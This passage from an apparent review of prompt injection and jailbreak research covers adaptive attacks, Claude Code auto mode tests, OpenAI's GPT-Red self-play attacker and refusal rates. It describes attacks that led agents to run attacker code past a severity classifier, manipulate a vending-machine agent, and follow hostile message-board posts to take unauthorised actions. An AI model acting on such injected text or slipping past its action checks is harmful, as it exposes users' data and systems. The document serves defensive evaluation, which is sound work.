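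But this argument is only about what a score can predict. The experiments don't show whether general robustness makes attacks harder, easier or neither, because none of them compared models that differed only in how well they handled ordinary variety in their inputs. General robustness might help in a way that training on attacks does not, for instance by making a model better at keeping track of what its user wanted.

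The undefended models provide more direct evidence against the claim that robustness to varied inputs is sufficient protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini both handled a wide variety of everyday requests, but search attacks succeeded in 100 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 per cent against GPT-5 Mini.

### The objection about computing power

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a lot of computing power. Real attackers have limited money and time, and a provider may close their accounts, so a defence that fails against the attacker in the paper might still be useful.

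They reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers usually assume a well-equipped attacker so that a test measures the defence and not the attacker's weakness. This assumption still allows for defences, such as encryption, that are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can carry out. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure in that way.

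Their results support this reply, because most of the attacks needed very little searching. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and at most 46 with one. The searches used more computation than these counts suggest, since Gemini reasoned at length about each new set of candidates, but still far from an unlimited amount.

The search often failed to break GPT-5 Mini within 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues predict that more queries would break it too, but they also report that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Several fresh starts might therefore help the attacker more than one longer search.

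A defence that can be broken may still force attackers to make many more attempts. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. If every submission had the same chance, an attacker would need about 250 tries on average instead of 9. That could deter someone who has to make each attempt on a real victim, but it matters much less to someone who can practise on their own copy of the product and then send the successful text to thousands of people. MELON's effect also varied between models. Against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent.

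VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent, still more than half. No attacks on the same model succeeded in a coding environment, so a result from one use of a model may not apply to another.

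### Protection outside the model

The twelve defences leave out an important group of systems, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. A hostile email therefore can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these designs because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The designs suit only some tasks, though. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent has to read the email before deciding what to do.

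Researchers still know little about how these designs would fare against a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews defences that control an agent from outside the model, and finds that most of their headline results come from static tests. Some developers have attacked their own systems. For example, CaMeL's developers showed ways their planning design could leak information. But nobody had yet tested these defences as systematically and independently as the tests that exposed weaknesses in defences inside the model. *AutoDojo* found that defences outside the model can also make an agent less useful.

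A check outside the model can protect secrets better than the model itself can. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an automated attacker that learnt from each response over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. In separate tests with their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all their secrets, the first two within ten rounds.

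Secrets are unusually easy to protect this way because the defender knows in advance what must not leak. It is much harder for a program to decide whether an email or a shell command serves the user's purpose. Developers often give that decision to another language model, which an attacker may also be able to mislead.

### Two results for Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a model to make such decisions. The agent can run commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask the user to approve many of them. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan web pages and files for hostile instructions.

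The approval prompts that Claude Code's auto mode replaced were a weak defence. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the usual requests, and 13.6 per cent of them rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The comparison covers inattentive users and obviously dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how well auto mode works against an attacker who has studied it.

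Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the result was the same for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so for Opus 5 they were a static attack set. The attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed its actions automatically. But against the newer Claude models they succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, even with permission checks switched off. The test could therefore barely measure how much protection auto mode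 itself added.

Observing no successes also leaves some uncertainty about similar attacks. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent tests, so the safer sample size is 72, the number of scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent would still be compatible with that result. The calculation doesn't cover attacks designed for the new system.

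Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), tested whether the zero would hold under a targeted attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. His test began with a request to summarise a web page. A series of steps that each looked like reasonable troubleshooting then led the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's computer. At one point Claude refused to run a suspicious program, but the attacker had expected this and had prepared for what Claude would do instead.

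wunderwuzzi reported success rates of 60 to 80 per cent. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack worked in three of five runs in its main form, and in three and four of five runs in two other versions. That is 10 successes in 15. With so few runs, the true rate for the main version could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes wunderwuzzi calling the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive".

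The two tests measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. The commissioned test estimated how often a varied list of existing attacks would succeed. The researcher looked for one attack that worked on this system and then measured how reliably it worked. His result does not show how many ideas he discarded or how many other attackers could have found the same attack. The commissioned figure may be closer to the actual risk for an average user who meets old attacks, but it understates the risk for someone targeted by a skilled attacker.

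They also tested different kinds of attack. The commissioned scenarios used indirect prompt injection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, first discussed wunderwuzzi's attack as indirect prompt injection too. He later accepted a reader's correction that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website, and called it a "confused environment attack". A defence that looks for hostile instructions has little to detect in such an attack. In a few runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

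In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) reached a similar result with a different method, getting the agent to run untrusted code from the internet in 6 of 10 trials. The classifier blocked the other four. It scores each action for severity and blocks anything above 50. In one blocked trial, it scored the decisive command at 78. In a successful trial, the risky step was part of a longer script the agent had written, and the classifier gave a score of 15. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another working attack, on earlier Claude models in auto mode and on OpenAI's Codex with automatic review.

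Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's defences helped. veganmosfet called the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode the hardest prompt injection challenge they had seen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Before the launch, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode's classifier for two weeks and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes it better evidence than a retest on the shared ones, but it doesn't show how the stronger classifier would perform if Apollo searched for new attacks against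 it.

Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". When wunderwuzzi reported his attack, the company replied that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier ...". Updates in early September narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, though Crosley notes that Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped this attack. Both wunderwuzzi and Willison recommend running coding agents in an isolated environment, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. An attacker who gets past the model and the classifier then has much less to steal or damage.

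## Training language models against a learning attacker

Adversarial training protected image models only when the attack ran inside the training loop. The counterpart for a language model is an attacker that is also a language model and keeps learning while the defender learns. In July 2026, OpenAI described such an attacker, GPT-Red, and how it had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The training greatly improved GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection, even in scenarios that were not in its training, but attacks succeeded more often in tests that differed more from the training.

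### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

OpenAI already trains its agents on tasks such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) converted these tasks into attack scenarios. For example, when an agent has to summarise a user's inbox, the training program stops it just before it reads one of the emails and lets GPT-Red rewrite its body. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the agent send private data to an outside address or delete a directory. OpenAI can convert new tasks in the same way, so the attacks can keep up with what its models learn to do.

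The threat model lets GPT-Red change only a single tool response (the text an agent gets back from a search or a mail service) or a few unimportant files, not the user's instructions or the agent's configuration. GPT-Red is usually given the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it can test a limited number of drafts on the defender. After a test, it is sometimes given a record of everything the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, information that few real attackers would have.

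When GPT-Red submits its final attack, automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. They might reject a fake search result that lacks the format of a real one. Invalid attacks earn no reward, because GPT-Red could otherwise be rewarded for faking parts of the system that no outsider controls.

If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. An agent that refused to read any email would be safe from this attack but fail the task. Training then adjusts both models, and the program picks another scenario.

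Jailbreaks need different scoring because they involve no user task to protect. A model grades how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Training rewards GPT-Red for raising that grade and the defender for lowering it. Two filters discard uninformative attacks. One removes those that already contain the harmful content and only ask for something like a translation, and the other removes those that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

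Some of the failures the attackers found were not security failures. In one scenario, the rules banned unusual symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the reply as a breach. In another, the defender had to produce valid computer-readable data, and the attacker asked for so many nested levels that the defender was likely to mismatch its brackets. This second failure is an ordinary mistake that the attacker found by deliberate search, and a more capable model might not make it.

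### Letting both sides learn

Wallace and colleagues tested whether training against a fixed attacker, which is simpler, works as well as training against one that learns. They trained a fairly small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a language model instructed to attack, a language model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender, an arrangement called self-play. On direct prompt injections that the defender had not trained on, its robustness rose fastest and ended highest with self-play.

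Because this comparison is controlled, it is better evidence about the training method than any comparison between finished models. However, it covers only direct injections and one small defender model.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it faced, but it did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a few types of attack. Self-play with a single defender often narrowed the attacker's methods too, so the team used many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learnt to look for each defender's weaknesses.

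Self-play can also cycle if the attacker forgets an old attack once the defender has learnt to resist it. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

### One long search or many separate tries

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with a search in which the attacker sees the result of each attempt and revises its draft. Both attackers used the same model, which was prompted rather than trained to attack and did not have the usual refusals. Both could query the defender the same number of times. The attack success rate was the share of test cases in which at least one attempt worked.

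The revising attacker succeeded in more cases for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew with larger budgets.

The advantage can come from narrowing down the possibilities step by step, as GPT-Red learned to do when it had to extract a four-digit PIN. Someone guessing blindly among 10,000 PINs needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If each reply reliably ruled out half of the remaining PINs, 14 replies would be enough. Kaneko and Baldwin measured the same effect.

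### Attacks on models up to GPT-5.5

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. By the end, GPT-Red could find working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.5, even though these models handled a huge variety of ordinary tasks and some had already trained on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red.

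OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the public competition against 13 models. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and people in 13 per cent.

Much of that gap probably comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query GPT-5.1 first. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

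GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had only a description of the system, but the simulation closely resembled it.

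### How far GPT-5.6's protection spreads

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The tests of the finished model range from attacks much like those in its training to kinds of work the attack training left out.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Relation to its attack training | Adaptive attacker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Same attacker, similar tasks | Yes | 0.05% of attacks succeed |
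| Saved direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Similar tasks, attacks from a specialised attacker | No | 4.1% succeed |
| Competition scenarios, attacked by GPT-Red | Same attacker, new scenarios | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Strongest held-out attacks, unseen datasets and coding | Harder attacks or new tasks | No | Model resists 50–89% |
| Saved attacks by people in the competition | New attackers and scenarios | No | None succeeds |

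The tests in the table differ in more than their distance from the training, so the results do not show a smooth decline. The 0.05 per cent and the figure below 4 per cent are averages over attempts. Many attempts are only drafts, so an attacker could fail on most of them and still break a scenario. If each attempt independently had a 4 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed 64 per cent of the time. GPT-Red's 84 per cent against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios and its 4 per cent against GPT-5.6 is a share of attempts, so the difference between them does not measure a fall in its success rate.

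The range of 50 to 89 per cent comes from deliberately difficult tests. In one, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In others, they excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, so the training carried over to attacks and tasks it had not included, but up to half of the hardest attacks still worked. Some test cases are ambiguous, so grading errors may make the model look slightly worse than it is.

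Perfect resistance to the competition's saved attacks sounds like the best result in the table, but it may be the least informative. People wrote those attacks in 2025 against older models, and none of them could adjust an attack to GPT-5.6. (The automatic grader recorded one success, which turned out to be a grading error.)

The improvement shows more clearly on saved attacks from a trained attacker. Those that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4.1 per cent against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's attacker discovered this strategy independently. Outside researchers found it at about the same time, and it had also been the most successful strategy in the public competition. GPT-5.1 had some robustness training, but none on GPT-Red's attacks. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the drop does not isolate GPT-Red's contribution.

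The order in which the models trained also matters. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. GPT-Red could revise its drafts during the live tests, but OpenAI did not report training it further against the finished GPT-5.6. Tseng and colleagues beat the first improved version of KataGo by training their attacker further against it. A similar test of GPT-5.6 would show much better how it withstands an attacker that keeps learning after the model's own training ends.

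In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks optimised against an older Claude model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading version of GPT-5.6. This is not very surprising, because the test took place in a coding agent, the one area that OpenAI had left out of GPT-5.6's attack training altogether.

### The cost in ability and refusals

Developers can make a model harder to attack by making it less useful. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and that the attack training left normal capabilities unaffected. This is plausible because the training rewarded the model for finishing the user's task. But neither the announcement nor the paper gives any figures, so outsiders can't compare any loss of usefulness with that caused by other defences, such as filters.

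### Jailbreaks and other attacks with less training

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages than on single text injections. Wallace and colleagues list all three as areas to extend. Good results on text injections don't show how GPT-5.6 would do on the other three.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a later report on the safety tests of a model released in September, shows how wide the gap could be for jailbreaks. It includes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by GPT-Red and other automated attackers. The table gives the percentage that each model refused without the extra filters OpenAI uses in its products.

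| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost never followed GPT-Red's direct injections, refused only 6 to 59 per cent of these jailbreaks. On four of the five subjects, it did at most slightly better than GPT-5.5. Learning to ignore unauthorised instructions apparently did little to help it recognise disguised harmful requests. However, the comparison unfairly favours GPT-6 Astra over the older models, because the attackers were told to break earlier GPT models.

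Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra scored high on the full set, so it must have refused most of those prompts too. Its training therefore carried over to at least one unfamiliar attacker.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI trained with the same types of data and methods. Both refused fewer of the jailbreaks than Astra did on every subject, which fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from safety training. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Astra, by contrast, handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones.

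OpenAI also tested Astra with adaptive attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach in response to the model's answers. These attackers were not used in Astra's training and were quite different from those that were. Given n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. This is stronger evidence than the results on the fixed set that robustness to jailbreaks can extend to new attackers, though these attackers still came from OpenAI.

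GPT-5.6 Sol had another weakness that its injection scores did not reveal. OpenAI placed agents in a simulated browsing task with a message board, whose posts urged them to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52 per cent of the runs in which it found the board, compared with 11 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treats this as a test of how agents communicate with one another, but the posts were also untrusted text containing instructions. The result shows that a model can resist nearly all the injections in one test and still follow hostile instructions in a setting that looks different. However, 52 per cent is not a normal failure rate, because the designers had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour.

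### The newest OpenAI models

OpenAI continued GPT-Red's approach with Astra. The share of queries on which the model withstood GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, and Astra reached 99.99 per cent against direct injections. GPT-Red revises its attacks as it goes, so it is adaptive, but it belongs to the same family of attackers that Astra trained against.

Gray Swan provided an outside check with a fixed set of 1,810 attacks saved from public competitions in early 2026. Averaged across the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

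Astra improved much more against GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacker, than against Gray Swan's attacks. Its failures per query on GPT-Red's indirect injections fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell by a factor of 3.2, or about 3.5 per attempt if the attempts were independent. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scenarios, but it suggests that part of the gain applies only to attacks like GPT-Red's.

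OpenAI updated the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, OpenAI, 2026). According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported on the same day that the model withstood 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. If these scores come from the same adaptive tests as Astra's, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra on indirect injections. The two models do equally well on direct injections, so a company that chose its email assistant by that score would miss the difference.

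GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test using requests for help evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests, although the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All versions with the full production safeguards also refused every request. The test used a fixed benchmark and no adaptive attacker, so it shows that OpenAI fixed a known gap but doesn't measure how hard it would be to find a new one.

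Other releases have also resisted attacks less well than their predecessors. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known injections through connected apps, down from 0.998 for the previous model, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding tests. Although newer models are usually more capable, developers evidently have to retest their resistance to attack with each release.

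### Anthropic's and Google's models

Anthropic tests its models against adaptive attackers. It tested Opus 4.8 in four settings where an agent might encounter hostile text, using an attacker that rewrites its attack in response to the model. It then ran a one-week bug bounty in which people attacked the model live. Anthropic also lists adaptive attackers and a live bounty among its tests of Claude Sonnet 5.

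Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, resisted adaptive attacks better than Opus 4.8 in the coding tests. The attacks had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario, according to figures that Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, takes from Anthropic's system card. If these are shares of attempts, about one attempt per scenario still succeeded against Fable 5 on average, compared with four against Opus 4.8. If they are shares of scenarios, the result is far stronger. Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same generation, had the best result Anthropic had yet seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

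Outside tests of Claude models give a mixed picture. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is the most useful because it used static and adaptive attacks on the same models. It covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judging models agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Static disguises, such as encoding a request, hardly ever worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal.

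Willison (2026) describes a more encouraging case. People tried to extract a secret from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 by sending it emails, and none of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. The senders could change their approach, though nothing suggests they had the tools or feedback that GPT-Red has. The agent also had explicit rules against obeying instructions in emails. The same model was much easier to attack when it controlled a computer through its screen, so its security evidently depended heavily on the task and setting.

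Anthropic's newest models, from November 2026, still rely on protection beyond the model itself. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 against automated attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran a static test on Gemini 3 Pro by replaying saved attacks. Neither study covers Google's models of late 2026.
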